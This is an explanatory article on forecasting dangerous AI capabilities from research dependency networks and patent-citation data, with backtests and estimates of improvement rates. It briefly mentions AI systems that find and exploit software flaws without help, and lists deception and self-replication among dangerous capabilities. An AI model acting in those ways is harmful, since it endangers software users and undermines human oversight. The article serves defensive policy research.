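# Forecasting which machine-learning advances unlock dangerous capabilities from research dependency networks

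## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Technology forecasting tries to predict when a new machine or technique will appear and how well it will work. It became a discipline after the Second World War, when, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the US government wanted to know which fields of technology would matter to its military. The same problem now arises in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Some AI systems can now help people break into computer networks. A research funder or government would like to know, before such an ability exists, which research it will depend on. The funder or government could then pay for defensive work sooner, hold other work back, or limit who sees the details.

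At present, warning of a dangerous capability tends to come from testing a finished system. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, not from training on security tasks. Anthropic let a group of large firms and software maintainers use the model first, so that they could repair their code before this model or a similar one became widely available. Their head start began only once the model existed. A funder who had known some years earlier where general progress in coding was heading could have started on the repairs then.

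The US government already funds forecasts of roughly this kind. *Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes (APTO)* (2023), a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), requested models that predict what particular technologies will be able to do and which investments would change the outcome. AI is the first field it lists. NSF then made five awards worth up to $51.4 million over five years. The program aims to improve American competitiveness, not safety, but the forecasting problem is much the same.

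### Reading a dependency network in two directions

A dependency network is a map of papers, methods or technology fields, with arrows showing which ones build on which. Researchers have drawn such maps from patents, scientific papers and expert judgement. The table below shows an invented network, far smaller than any real one. It has seven advances, with an arrow from each advance to those that build on it.

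| Advance | What it adds | Builds directly on | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-input method | A model can take in very long texts at a bearable cost | (nothing in this network) | 1 |
| Program checker | Software scores a model's code by running it | (nothing in this network) | 1 |
| Trial-and-error training | A model gets better at coding by practising against the checker | Program checker | 2 |
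| Contract reader | A model finds clauses that conflict in long legal contracts | Long-input method | 2 |
| Whole-project reader | A model traces how one part of a large program affects another | Long-input method | 3 |
| Command-running agent | A model runs commands, reads the results and tries again | Trial-and-error training | 4 |
| Unaided break-in | A system finds a flaw in someone else's software and exploits it with no human help | Whole-project reader; command-running agent | 6 |

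An advance is upstream of the advances that build on it, and they are downstream of it. For example, the long-input method is upstream of the contract reader, and the unaided break-in is downstream of nearly everything else.

Reading the network forwards means starting from an advance and asking what it will unlock. One arrow from the long-input method leads to the contract reader, which leads to nothing further, and another leads to the whole-project reader and then to the break-in. Reading backwards means starting from a capability and asking what it needs. The break-in needs the whole-project reader and the command-running agent, which in turn depend on the long-input method, trial-and-error training and the program checker. Five of the other six advances are therefore upstream of the break-in, and the contract reader is the exception.

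Both readings have real examples. NSF's call for proposals mentions highly manoeuvrable but unstable aircraft, which became practical once a computer could adjust the control surfaces fast enough to keep them steady. Someone reading forwards from the computer would have had to think of aerodynamics among many other uses. An aircraft designer reading backwards had an easier job, because the designer already knew what was missing. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives a much older case. In 1714 Emanuel Swedenborg observed, correctly and nearly two centuries before such a machine flew, that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight. He had named a requirement, but nothing in his observation pointed to the engine that would eventually meet it.

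Forecasters call this backcasting. As the National Research Council describes it, planners imagine a future, work back from it to the present, and identify signposts along the way to watch for. But somebody has to imagine the right future first. The table looks easy to read because it was filled in afterwards, when the break-in was already known. At the end of year 3 in the invented network, only five of the seven advances exist. The map has no point for the break-in and no arrow into it, so a forecaster would have to add both by hand.

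Only some upstream advances are enabling advances, meaning that a given later capability would not have been reached without them, or would have come much later. Suppose that in year 2 someone had also built a search tool that fetched the relevant pieces of a large program for the model. The whole-project reader might then have arrived on time without any long-input method. The long-input method would still be upstream of the break-in, because that is how events went, but it would no longer be an enabling advance, and delaying it would have gained a government very little. Similarly, Sandberg notes that a computer needs switching components, but these can be relays, vacuum tubes or transistors.

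In work on AI safety rules, Pistillo and Stix (2024) present a related idea in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. They define "precursory capabilities" as simpler skills without which a more advanced one is impossible, and propose arranging them by how close they are to a dangerous one. They took the idea from the event trees that engineers use in nuclear safety. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) also proposes that standards bodies agree on a common list. Precursory capabilities are skills that a tester can look for in an existing model, whereas a dependency network consists of pieces of research, which may precede any such model by years.

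### Danger, lead time and backtests

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm, such as giving substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) roughly quantified this harm as tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. They listed nine such capabilities, including deception, long-horizon planning and the ability of a system to spread copies of itself. They deliberately left out generally useful abilities, such as understanding text and browsing the internet, but granted that these could matter too. The omission is awkward for anyone drawing a dependency network, because upstream advances are mostly generally useful ones, such as the long-input method, which is not dangerous in itself.

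Differential technology development means speeding up technologies that reduce a risk and delaying those that increase it, so that protection arrives first. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sandberg's example is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Several organisations are racing to put it in place before anyone has a quantum computer powerful enough to break today's codes.

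How much can be done depends on the lead time, the interval between when a forecast could identify an advance and when the capability appears. In the table, five years pass between the long-input method and the break-in, but the lead time is shorter because nobody has a reason to connect the two in year 1. If forecasters could first have made the connection in year 3, when they saw a model follow the workings of a whole program, the lead time is three years. If they also needed to see the command-running agent, the lead time is two years.

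To test a forecasting method without waiting years for the outcome, researchers run a backtest. They give the method only data from before a past date and score its predictions against what happened afterwards. NSF suggested building a model on data up to some year and testing its predictions for five or more years later. For example, a model built on data up to 1980 would predict the best computer chips of 1990. For scoring, NSF mentioned measures such as log-loss, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 90 per cent and about 2.3 if it was 10 per cent. NSF also proposed comparing each model with a plain extension of past trends, which shows whether the model improves on that simpler method.

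In a backtest, the people who build the method know how history turned out and can fit the method to it without meaning to. This weakness is hard to remove. NSF's partial remedy is to build a model on some technologies and test it on others.

### Activity and capability

Many measures drawn from patents and papers track activity, meaning how much work people are doing in a field and how much others draw on it. Probasco and Schoeberl (2024), in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, use two typical ones. They group papers that cite one another into clusters, then measure how many papers a cluster has added in the last five years, compared with clusters of similar size and age, and how often papers in other clusters cite it. Capability is a different quantity, which NSF defines as the state-of-the-art technical performance of an artefact or method, separate from how much people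 make or use it.

A forecast of research activity can be a poor guide to what systems will be able to do. Imagine that 50 papers cite the long-input method in year 1 and 5,000 cite it in year 3, most of them about contracts, medical records and other long documents. A forecaster who predicted that increase would have been right about activity but would still know nothing about break-ins. Rising activity may be a reason to look harder at a field, since attention and money often go where progress is possible, but predicting what systems will be able to do requires separate evidence. Probasco and Schoeberl think data alone cannot identify scientific revolutions before they happen, though they write that many decision-makers hope large data sets and AI will do so.

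### What a useful forecast has to get right

A forecast could be accurate in some respects and still not help the funder or government that asked for it. We judge each of the following cases against five requirements.

1. The dependence is real. An arrow has to record that one advance needed another. Authors also cite earlier work out of courtesy, or to disagree with it, and a map built from citations contains all of these. The check is to take the earlier advance away and ask whether the later one would still have come at about the same time.

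2. The forecast singles the advance out from many others. All of machine learning depends on electricity, which is true and no help at all. Pistillo and Stix compare the skills of a burglar: opening a vault takes hand-eye coordination, but so do countless harmless activities, whereas skill with locks leads to something much more specific. A method that flags the right advance along with 500 others has left nearly all of the work undone, so its false alarms have to count against it.

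3. The capability is dangerous. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, Sandberg recounts, and American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. A citation map might well have led from Ufimtsev's work to later work on radar, but somebody would still have had to see what it meant for war. Sandberg thinks such judgements are easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones from the energies involved, long before anyone built one.

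4. The warning comes early. The lead time has to be longer than the time it takes to build a defence or pass a rule. Existing reporting duties offer much less. Under the EU's AI Act, as Pistillo and Stix describe it, a developer has up to two weeks to notify the European Commission after learning that a model meets, or will meet, the test for "high-impact capabilities". Once a capability exists there may be no further delay before people use it, because a company can send new software to a billion devices overnight. Papers, for their part, appear some time after the discoveries they report. This requirement also pulls against the two before it: the earlier the forecast, the less there is to show which advance matters or what harm it could do.

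5. Someone can act on it. For the National Research Council a forecast succeeds if the decisions that people base on it turn out better than they would have without it, and accuracy is only a means to that. Sandbrink et al (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, make a similar point about changing the order in which technologies arrive, which takes both foresight and some power over timing. If the long-input method is already running on thousands of computers by the time a forecaster picks it out, no funder can delay it, whatever the merits of delay. The same funder could still pay for people to look for flaws in widely used software, and would have three years to do it.

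## A patent network that predicted where inventors would patent

Patents are convenient for building a dependency network because each one lists earlier related patents and the patent office sorts it into a technical field. In *Innovation Network*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) used 1.8 million US patents to measure how often inventors in each field cited work from every other field up to 1994. They then tested whether these citation patterns predicted how much inventors would patent in each field from 1995 to 2004.

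Economists had usually assumed either that all fields draw on one common stock of knowledge or that each field builds only on its own past. A network also allows for cases in between, where a field can depend heavily on a few others and hardly at all on the rest.

Each point in this network is a whole field. Researchers commonly sort US patents into 6 broad categories, 36 subcategories and 484 patent classes, and the three economists ran their tests on both subcategories and classes. The strength of an arrow is the share of one field's citations that go to another. For example, patents for computer peripherals cite patents for computer communications more than the reverse, because communications patents build more on electrical and electronic fields. Drugs are at the edge of the network. Electrical devices and materials handling are more central, meaning that more of the dependence between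 fields passes through them.

The map changes slowly. The economists drew it separately for 1975–84, 1985–94 and 1995–2004 and compared the strengths of the arrows. The correlation was above 0.9 between consecutive decades and above 0.8 between the first and last, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without this stability, a map from 1994 would be little use for predicting patenting in 2004.

### The formula for expected patenting

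Suppose that patents on X-ray equipment often cite measuring instruments that are about seven years old. If inventors patent unusually many measuring instruments in 1990, we might expect more X-ray patents around 1997. The economists' formula adds up all the effects of this kind:

P̂(j, t) = Σₖ Σₐ CiteFlow(j→k, a) × P(k, t − a)

- P̂(j, t) is expected patenting in field j in year t, such as X-ray equipment in 1997.
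- k stands for each upstream field in turn, such as measuring instruments. The first sum runs over every field except j itself.
- a is the diffusion lag, the number of years between an upstream patent and the later patents that cite it. The second sum runs from 1 to 10 years.
- P(k, t − a) is the number of patents in field k from a years earlier. For a lag of seven years and a target of 1997, it is the number from 1990.
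- CiteFlow(j→k, a) is the rate at which patents in field j cite patents in field k that are a years old, for each patent in k. The economists measured it on the years before 1995, and weighted the citations so that a patent with fifty references counts no more than a patent with five.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there were 2,000 new patents on measuring instruments in 1990 and the rate at a seven-year lag is 0.01. Those patents add 20 to the number of X-ray patents expected in 1997. Measuring-instrument patents from 1991 contribute at a six-year lag, those from 1992 at a five-year lag, and so on. Every other upstream field contributes in the same way.

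The lag matters because knowledge takes time to reach distant fields. One year after an invention, 81 per cent of the patents that cite it come from its own broad category. After ten years the figure is 75 per cent.

The economists left field j out of the sum to see what the other fields contributed. Most citations go to patents in the same field, so a field's own past is usually the best guide to its future. But a field can grow for years because of government funding or a booming industry, and its past would then predict its future without the network. They also ran each test with the field's own patents included.

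The formula guarantees only one year of warning. Its citation rates all come from before 1995, but its upstream patent counts run up to the year before the forecast year. A forecast for 1995 needs patents only up to 1994. A forecast for 2004 needs patents from 1994 to 2003, and at the end of 1994 a forecaster would have had only the first of those ten years. Forecasting more than a year ahead therefore requires guessing what upstream inventors will do in the meantime. Even one year of warning is doubtful in practice, because the study counts only patents that the office eventually granted, and nobody in 1994 had a full count of that year's successful applications. The economists stopped at 2004 to leave five years for the office to finish its reviews.

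### Results for 1995 to 2004

Two fields, coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology, illustrate how the prediction works. Inventors patented at similar rates in both between 1975 and 1984. Before 1995, nuclear and X-ray patents took about a quarter of their upstream input from electrical measuring and testing, while coatings depended to a similar degree on a group of miscellaneous chemicals. Between 1985 and 1994, patenting grew much less in measuring and testing than in miscellaneous chemicals. Coatings then grew twice as much as nuclear and X-ray technology in the ten years after 1995, as the network would suggest. The economists chose this pair as an illustration, and a single pair could easily be a coincidence.

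Across all 36 subcategories, expected patenting explained about 55 per cent of the variation in actual patenting. A field with 10 per cent more expected patenting had about 8 per cent more actual patenting, or 9 per cent when the formula included the field's own past patenting.

Much of that 55 per cent could reflect size, since a large field tends to stay large and to have large neighbours. The economists therefore tested whether a field patented more than usual when its upstream fields had recently been busy. They compared each field only with its own average and removed any change common to all fields in a given year. The link remained strong, but the network explained only 14 per cent of the variation within fields.

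| Test | Fields compared | Rise in actual patenting for each 10% rise in expected patenting |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in size between fields | 36 subcategories | about 8% |
| Ups and downs within each field | 36 subcategories | about 8.5% |
| Ups and downs within each field | 353 patent classes | 3–4% |
| Ten-year totals, allowing for earlier size | 353 patent classes | about 3.5% |

The link is much weaker in the finer patent classes, and small numbers don't seem to be the reason. Counts in a class with five or ten patents a year vary a lot by chance, but when the economists repeated the ten-year comparison on the 175 classes with at least 50 patents a year, the figure fell further, to about 2.7 per cent. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use such a network to find a single advance, which is far smaller than any patent class.

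Linked fields might also rise and fall together without depending on each other. A boom in demand for computers, for example, could increase patenting in a dozen fields at once. To check for this, the economists tested whether patenting in downstream fields predicted patenting upstream, and they report in a summary for VoxEU that it did not. This makes a shared boom a less likely explanation. The later inventors may still not have needed the earlier work, though, because lawyers and patent examiners also add citations.

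Nearly all of the predictive power came from the ten upstream classes that each class cited most. The next ten added no measurable predictive power, and neither did fields in a different broad category. This helps a forecaster who wants a short list of fields to watch, but it also means the method may be weakest when an advance in one field enables something in a distant one, such as a computing technique that proves useful in biology.

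### Forecasting growth instead of size

In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) objected that earlier work predicted levels of patenting, which are persistent and therefore easy to predict. For example, no network is needed to predict that drugs will produce more patents next year than buttons. They set out to forecast growth instead, which varies much more from year to year.

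The objection applies mainly to the 55 per cent, because the test behind the 14 per cent had already removed each field's usual size. But for that test, the economists calculated each field's average and the strength of the link from the same years they were trying to explain. They therefore showed that a map from before 1995 fits what happened afterwards, but did not make a forecast that someone could have written down in 1994.

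Pichler and colleagues studied nearly 10 million US patents from 1836 to 2017, in about 650 fields. They first checked whether a field grows at a similar rate to its neighbours, meaning the fields its patents cite. In the network as it stood in 2000, fields with fast-growing neighbours also tended to grow fast over the next ten years. When they rewired the network at random 1,000 times, the pattern disappeared on average. In the real network, the pattern has grown stronger over the decades.

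To explain the pattern, they built a model in which new knowledge in a field comes from research effort and from the existing knowledge in the fields it draws on. In the long run, a field's growth rate settles at

gᵢ = αλᵢ + β × (weighted average of the growth rates of the fields it draws on, including itself)

where λᵢ is the growth rate of research effort in the field, α measures how much that effort matters, and β measures how much existing knowledge matters. The weights are the citation shares.

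Their simplest example has only two technologies. Each draws equally on itself and on the other, and α and β are both 0.5. The equations become

g₁ = 0.5λ₁ + 0.25(g₁ + g₂)

g₂ = 0.5λ₂ + 0.25(g₁ + g₂)

Adding them gives g₁ + g₂ = λ₁ + λ₂. Suppose research effort grows by 2 per cent a year in technology 1 and 5 per cent in technology 2, so the two rates sum to 7 per cent. Technology 1 then grows by 1 + 1.75 = 2.75 per cent a year, and technology 2 by 2.5 + 1.75 = 4.25 per cent.

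Now suppose a funder doubles the growth of research in technology 1, from 2 to 4 per cent, and leaves research in technology 2 unchanged. The total rises to 9 per cent. Technology 1 grows by 2 + 2.25 = 4.25 per cent, and technology 2 by 2.5 + 2.25 = 4.75 per cent. Technology 2 has gained half a percentage point only because it is connected to technology 1.

The same mathematics works for hundreds of fields. For any one of them, a funder can rank the other fields by how much extra research in each would speed up the chosen field. Pichler and colleagues found five fields, including multipurpose hand tools, that would gain more from research elsewhere than from research of their own. All five relied heavily on a class that covers medical diagnosis and surgery. A government could also use the ranking to slow down a dangerous field, but it would have to slow an entire upstream field and everything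 else that builds on it. Slowing hand tools this way, for example, would mean holding back surgery, which few governments would accept.

For the forecasts, the researchers fitted their model to data from 1947 to 2002 and predicted patenting in each year from 2003 to 2017. They compared it with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that forecasts each field from its own past alone. This is close to the comparison with past trends that NSF requested in its call for proposals, and it is a much better backtest than the earlier study's.

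They made two sets of forecasts. In the first, the model received the actual growth of each field's neighbours after 2002, and its average gain over ARIMA was 28 per cent. This shows how much the neighbours matter, but a forecaster at the time would have had to predict their growth first. In the second, which is the relevant test for early warning, the model had no information from after 2002, and its average gain was about 20 per cent.

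Both gains are differences between two percentage errors. If a field produced 100 patents, and ARIMA predicted 160 while the network model predicted 140, the errors are 60 and 40 per cent and the gain is 20 percentage points. A few fields with very large ARIMA errors can raise the average gain considerably, so the share of fields that improved also matters. When the neighbours' future was known, forecasts improved for 86 per cent of fields. When it was not, they improved for 63 per cent, and the network model was significantly worse than ARIMA for 18 per cent.

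Still, the average gain was positive in all 15 years, a much longer lead time than the single year in the earlier study. This is good evidence that upstream activity helps predict downstream activity, but the study did not forecast capability.

### A map drawn from the wording of patents

Fields can be connected by the wording of their patents as well as by citations. In *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2025) compared the wording of 6.5 million patent abstracts from 1976 to 2021, sorted into 128 fields. They removed very common and very rare words, gave more weight to words typical of some fields and unusual in others, and calculated how similar each pair of fields was. Two abstracts that both mention "machine learning" and "maintenance" would count as similar even if neither patent cited the other.

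This map has links that the citation map lacks. Citations are concentrated in a few pairs of fields, while similar wording is spread more evenly across the network. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues suggest that citations mostly reflect leading technologies, while wording also reflects a broader range of technical features, perhaps including small improvements.

The text links were also more closely related to patenting than the citation links were. When patenting rose by 10 per cent in fields with similar wording, it rose by about 5.4 per cent in a given field, compared with about 1.1 per cent for fields connected by citations. The positive effect of the text links disappeared when the researchers replaced the similarity scores with random numbers.

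Both figures fell when the researchers controlled for a field's accumulated patents and its numbers of inventors and applicants, to about 1.2 per cent for text and 0.1 per cent for citations. Fields have long moved together, and much of what looks like influence from neighbours may be each field continuing on its own path. This supports Pichler and colleagues' objection about persistence.

The text map also doesn't show the direction of a link, because the similarity score between two fields is the same both ways. Two fields can use the same words without either building on the other. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know which advance builds on which. It might be sensible to use wording to find possible links, then look for other evidence of their direction.

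Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues also examined timing. Over the whole period, they found no consistent response in a field when patenting jumped in related fields. From 1995 onwards, such a jump raised the field's own patenting within five years, but the effect then faded. When a field became better connected to others, the effect took more than five years to appear but lasted longer. A lead time of several years would be useful to a funder. However, these results describe past data and are not a backtest. The researchers leave forecasting from patent text to future work.

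### The problem of field-sized units

All these maps treat a field as a single point, so none of them can pick out one advance within it. The invented network in the previous section led from a long-input method and a program checker to an unaided break-in. All seven of its advances would probably belong to one subcategory, computer hardware and software. Each arrow between them would then be a field citing itself, and Acemoglu and colleagues left such citations out of their main test. At best, the formula would predict more computing patents, without distinguishing harmful inventions, such as tools for breaking into other people's computers, from harmless ones, such as accounting programs.

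In the original study, Acemoglu and colleagues could drop any single subcategory and still find that the network predicted patenting, but they had to keep at least some of the computing and communication fields. Both areas boomed from 1995 to 2004. The network may predict well in general, or it may mainly have reflected how one unusually important group of technologies spread to neighbouring fields.

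The economists also leave open whether large leaps behave like ordinary inventions. Their data cover all patents, and most patents are routine. In *Modeling Innovation Ecosystem Dynamics through Interacting Reinforced Bernoulli Processes*, Aletti, Crimaldi and colleagues modelled only heavily cited patents, using US data from 1980 to 2018. They found that success in one category made success in others more likely, though the interaction was well short of the maximum their model allows. But they used the broadest categories, and a heavily cited patent is not necessarily a leap.

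A new kind of technology may not have a field when it first appears. Pichler and colleagues used a fixed list of fields and acknowledged that this leaves out the emergence of breakthroughs. The list also adds some hindsight to their backtest, because it comes from the latest version of the classification, which a forecaster in 2002 did not have. Lafond and Kim (2017), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, measured how much such lists change. Of the patents granted in 1976, 40 per cent were in a different main class by 2015. Reclassified patents had on average more than twice as many citations as the rest, partly because they were older, but the difference remained among patents of the same year and original class. Computing and electronics patents often moved to a different broad category, while drug patents mostly stayed where they were.

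This is a problem for forecasts about machine learning, because the categories are least settled in the areas where its patents are likely to be. The problem is also worse for new technologies, because patent offices reclassify recent patents more often than older ones, according to *The evolving boundary of green technology* (2025). A study's result can therefore depend on the date of its database.

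One solution is to look for new fields before the patent office recognises them. In *Prediction of Emerging Technologies Based on Analysis of the U.S. Patent Citation Network*, Érdi, Makovi and colleagues (2012) described each patent by where its citations came from among the 36 subcategories, excluding its own, and grouped patents with similar profiles. In agriculture, food and textiles, data up to the start of 1991 showed a distinct cluster of patents that closely matched a class the office created six years later, in 1997. Neither of the forecasting models above could have predicted the emergence of a new field.

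But this was a single example, and the researchers chose the subcategory partly because they knew that a new class had appeared there. They did not count how many equally promising clusters elsewhere never led to a new class. They also warn that small clusters are unreliable and that experts should review any candidate. Very new technologies would also be hard to detect, because a patent is most likely to be cited about 15 months after it is issued.

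Another option is a much smaller unit. In *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*, Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026) treated each first-time pairing of two patent codes as a new technology. For example, the first patent to carry both a code for neural networks and a code for gene analysis would count as one. They found 201,710 such pairings in US patents from 2002 to 2022 and used information from each pairing's first year to try to predict how later inventors would reuse it.

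Yousef and colleagues' predictions scored 0.914 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on the year a pairing first appeared scored 0.874, so everything specific to the technology added only about 0.04. The researchers think the year predicts so well mainly because the kinds of things people patent have changed over time.

A pairing of codes is much closer in scope to a single advance than a field is. But inventors produced nearly 10,000 new pairings a year, and a funder would still have to work out which could lead to something dangerous.

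## How fast technologies improve, estimated from patent citations

Patent networks can help forecast how much inventors will patent, but a funder worried about a dangerous capability needs to know what machines will be able to do. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) tried to get closer to this by using the centrality of a technology's patents in the citation network to estimate how fast the technology improves. Their measure accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in improvement rates.

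### Choosing the patents

The method starts by collecting the patents in one technology domain. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020), a companion paper that released the data, defines a domain as a group of artefacts that perform the same function using the same scientific principles. For example, solar panels and wind turbines both generate electricity but are separate domains because they rely on different physics.

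Patent classes don't follow this definition. *Patent Citation Data in Social Science Research* (Jaffe and de Rassenfosse, 2016), a review of research that uses patent citations, mentions a US subclass for "dispensing of semi-solid materials" that contained both a manure spreader and a toothpaste tube. The two inventions have the same function and little else in common. To solve this problem, the researchers looked for overlapping classes in the American and international classification systems and kept the patents that appear in both classes.

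### Measuring centrality

The next step is to follow the citations. If one patent cites a second, which cites a third, the three form a search path. A patent is central if it connects many earlier patents to many later ones. Hummon and Doreian introduced this kind of analysis in 1989 to trace the development of DNA theory through scientific papers.

Suppose that a patent for positioning the head of a disk drive cites two earlier patents, one on a magnetic coating and one on a read head. A patent for a sealed drive cites the head positioner, and patents for a laptop drive and a server drive both cite the sealed drive. Separately, a patent for a smoother coating cites the original coating, and three minor variations cite the smoother coating. In a simplified version of the measure, we multiply the number of patents upstream of a patent by the number downstream of it:

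| Invented patent | Direct citations received | Patents upstream | Patents downstream | Pairs connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head positioner | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Sealed drive | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Smoother coating | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The smoother coating has the most citations, but the head positioner connects twice as many pairs. Some evidence suggests that search paths follow real technical history. Fontana, Nuvolari and Verspagen used them to analyze patents on local area networks, which connect computers within a building. According to Jaffe and de Rassenfosse, the main path made economic and engineering sense and was consistent with qualitative accounts of how the Ethernet standard developed.

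Raw counts are biased, for example towards older patents, which have had longer to gather descendants. The researchers therefore rewired the citation network at random 1,000 times and calculated every patent's score in each version. If a patent scores 600 in the real network, and its random scores average 400 with a standard deviation of 100, it is two standard deviations more central than expected by chance. They then ranked each patent against others filed in the same year, on a scale from 0 to 1.

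The best predictor of how fast a domain improves was the centrality of the patents its patents cite, not that of its own patents. This helps with forecasting because the patents a new patent cites have usually been in the network for years, so forecasters can measure their centrality before anyone has had time to cite the new patent.

### The fitted equation and its accuracy

Triulzi and colleagues fitted the relationship to 30 technologies whose performance other researchers had measured over time, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. With rounded coefficients, which reproduce the published estimates to within about 4 per cent, the equation is

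rate ≈ e^(6.2*C* − 4.85)

where *C* is the average centrality of the patents that the domain cites. Solar panels have a *C* of 0.488, so the exponent is about −1.82 and the estimated rate is 0.16, or 16 per cent a year. An increase of 0.1 in *C* nearly doubles the rate.

These rates are slopes on a logarithmic scale, so a technology with a rate of *r* improves by a factor of e^*r* each year. At low rates this is almost the same as an ordinary percentage, but a rate of 100 per cent multiplies performance by 2.7 each year, not 2.

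| Technology | What was measured | Measured rate (% a year) | Estimated rate (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milling machines | Power relative to accuracy | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Permanent magnets | Energy stored per unit of volume | 4.8 | 17.9 |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 9.5 | 16.1 |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs (units of DNA) read per dollar | 29.3 | 12.4 |
| Electronic computation | Computations per second | 33.0 | 102.0 |
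| Memory chips | Transistors per chip | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Optical telecommunications | Bandwidth and distance per dollar | 65.1 | 37.5 |

Of the 30 estimates, 21 are within a factor of two of the measured rate. The method is good at separating slow mechanical technologies from fast electronic ones, but it can be badly wrong about a particular technology. Two of the large errors are in areas that matter for dangerous capabilities. The estimate for genome sequencing is less than half the measured rate, and the estimate for electronic computation is three times the measured rate.

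To choose the predictor, the researchers repeatedly fitted the equation to a random half of the domains and tested it on the other half. They did this for each year up to 2015, using only patents granted by that year. This tests whether the method works for technologies it was not fitted to, but it is weaker than a full backtest because the measured rates come from each technology's whole record, not only from the years after the patents. Some records also have few data points, with only five for fuel cells.

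An earlier study of 28 of these domains, by Benson and Magee, came closer to a forecast by comparing patent citations with improvement over the following ten years. Jaffe and de Rassenfosse report that domains in the study improved faster when their patents received more citations and cited newer patents. Citations therefore seem to contain some information about future performance, at least for a whole technology.

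### Estimates for 1,757 domains

Once the equation exists, it needs only patents as input, so it can estimate how fast a technology improves even if nobody has measured its performance. Singh, Triulzi and Magee did this for nearly the whole US patent system in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020). They sorted the patents into 1,757 domains, with estimated rates from 1.9 to 228.8 per cent a year. Performance takes about 36 years to double at the lowest rate and multiplies nearly tenfold every year at the highest.

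The fastest domains are mostly software. Machine learning is not among the domains named in the study's tables. The closest is image analysis, at 42.1 per cent a year, meaning performance multiplies by about 1.5 annually. That is faster than 26 of the 30 technologies with measured rates, but it ranks far below the fastest domains in the study.

The highest estimates deserve little confidence. The top estimate is about three and a half times the fastest measured rate, which was 65.1 per cent a year for optical telecommunications. The equation also overestimated the rate for electronic computation, which had the highest centrality of the 30 measured technologies. Because the estimated rate rises exponentially with centrality, a small error in centrality produces a large error in the rate, especially for the fastest-improving software domains.

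The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is about 256 per cent a year on the logarithmic scale, higher than any of the 1,757 patent-based estimates. At the rate estimated for image analysis, a 13-fold improvement would take about six years.

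The two figures measure different things. Image analysis is only one use of machine learning, and the cost of running a model can fall because of better chips, smaller models or competition between sellers. Estimates for AI also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. It also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the price of a language model's output fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Even so, someone who had relied on the patent estimate for image analysis would probably have expected much slower progress than AI has made.

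### Why a rate does not identify a new ability

Suppose an AI system can already find a certain kind of software flaw for $1,000. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, it will be about $77 after one year and $6 after two. A government could use this rate to estimate when criminals will be able to afford thousands of searches, but only if it knows that the system can find the flaw at all.

A technology's rate of improvement doesn't by itself predict new abilities. Base pairs per dollar measures how much DNA a laboratory can afford to read, but not what biologists will learn to do with the result. To forecast a new ability from a rate, a forecaster has to know which measure the ability depends on and what level it requires. The required level is particularly hard to know beforehand. If nobody knows how reliable an AI agent must be to complete a break-in unaided, a forecast of its reliability in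 2029 can't be used to predict when it will be able to do so.

A rate of improvement also does not identify the advance responsible for it. The number of transistors on a chip has followed a steady curve for decades while engineers replaced one manufacturing technique with another. The curve combines the effects of all these techniques, and the patent estimate averages over all the patents that the domain cites.

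### How much a patent citation proves

All of these methods assume that citations record dependence, at least on average. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty tested this in 2000 by asking inventors about the patents cited in their own. Inventors were significantly more likely to report that an earlier patent had influenced them if their own patent cited it. But Jaffe and de Rassenfosse call citations a valid but noisy indicator, because perhaps as many as half of them did not correspond to any influence the inventors could report.

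Fewer than a third of the inventors said they knew the cited work well. About a third had learned of it only after finishing their own invention, for example while preparing the patent application, and another third had never known of it. Inventors cannot have drawn on a patent they discovered afterwards, though the same idea may have reached them another way.

Many of these unfamiliar citations come from patent examiners, the officials who decide whether an invention is new. From 2001, US patents recorded which citations the examiner had added. Alcácer and Gittelman used these records in *How do I know what you know?* (2004) to study all 442,839 patents granted between January 2001 and August 2003, with 5.4 million citations. Examiners had added 40 per cent of all the citations, but an average of 67 per cent of those on each patent. The overall share is lower because some patents have very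 long lists of citations, supplied mostly by applicants. Examiners added every citation on about 40 per cent of patents.

Inventors don't supply all of the remaining citations either, since companies hire lawyers and professional searchers to look for earlier patents. Patent attorneys surveyed for *Beyond the front page* (Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues, 2025) estimated that inventors supply only 20 to 29 per cent of the patent citations in the formal lists that applicants submit, and 29 to 38 per cent of those in the body of the document, where the applicant describes the invention.

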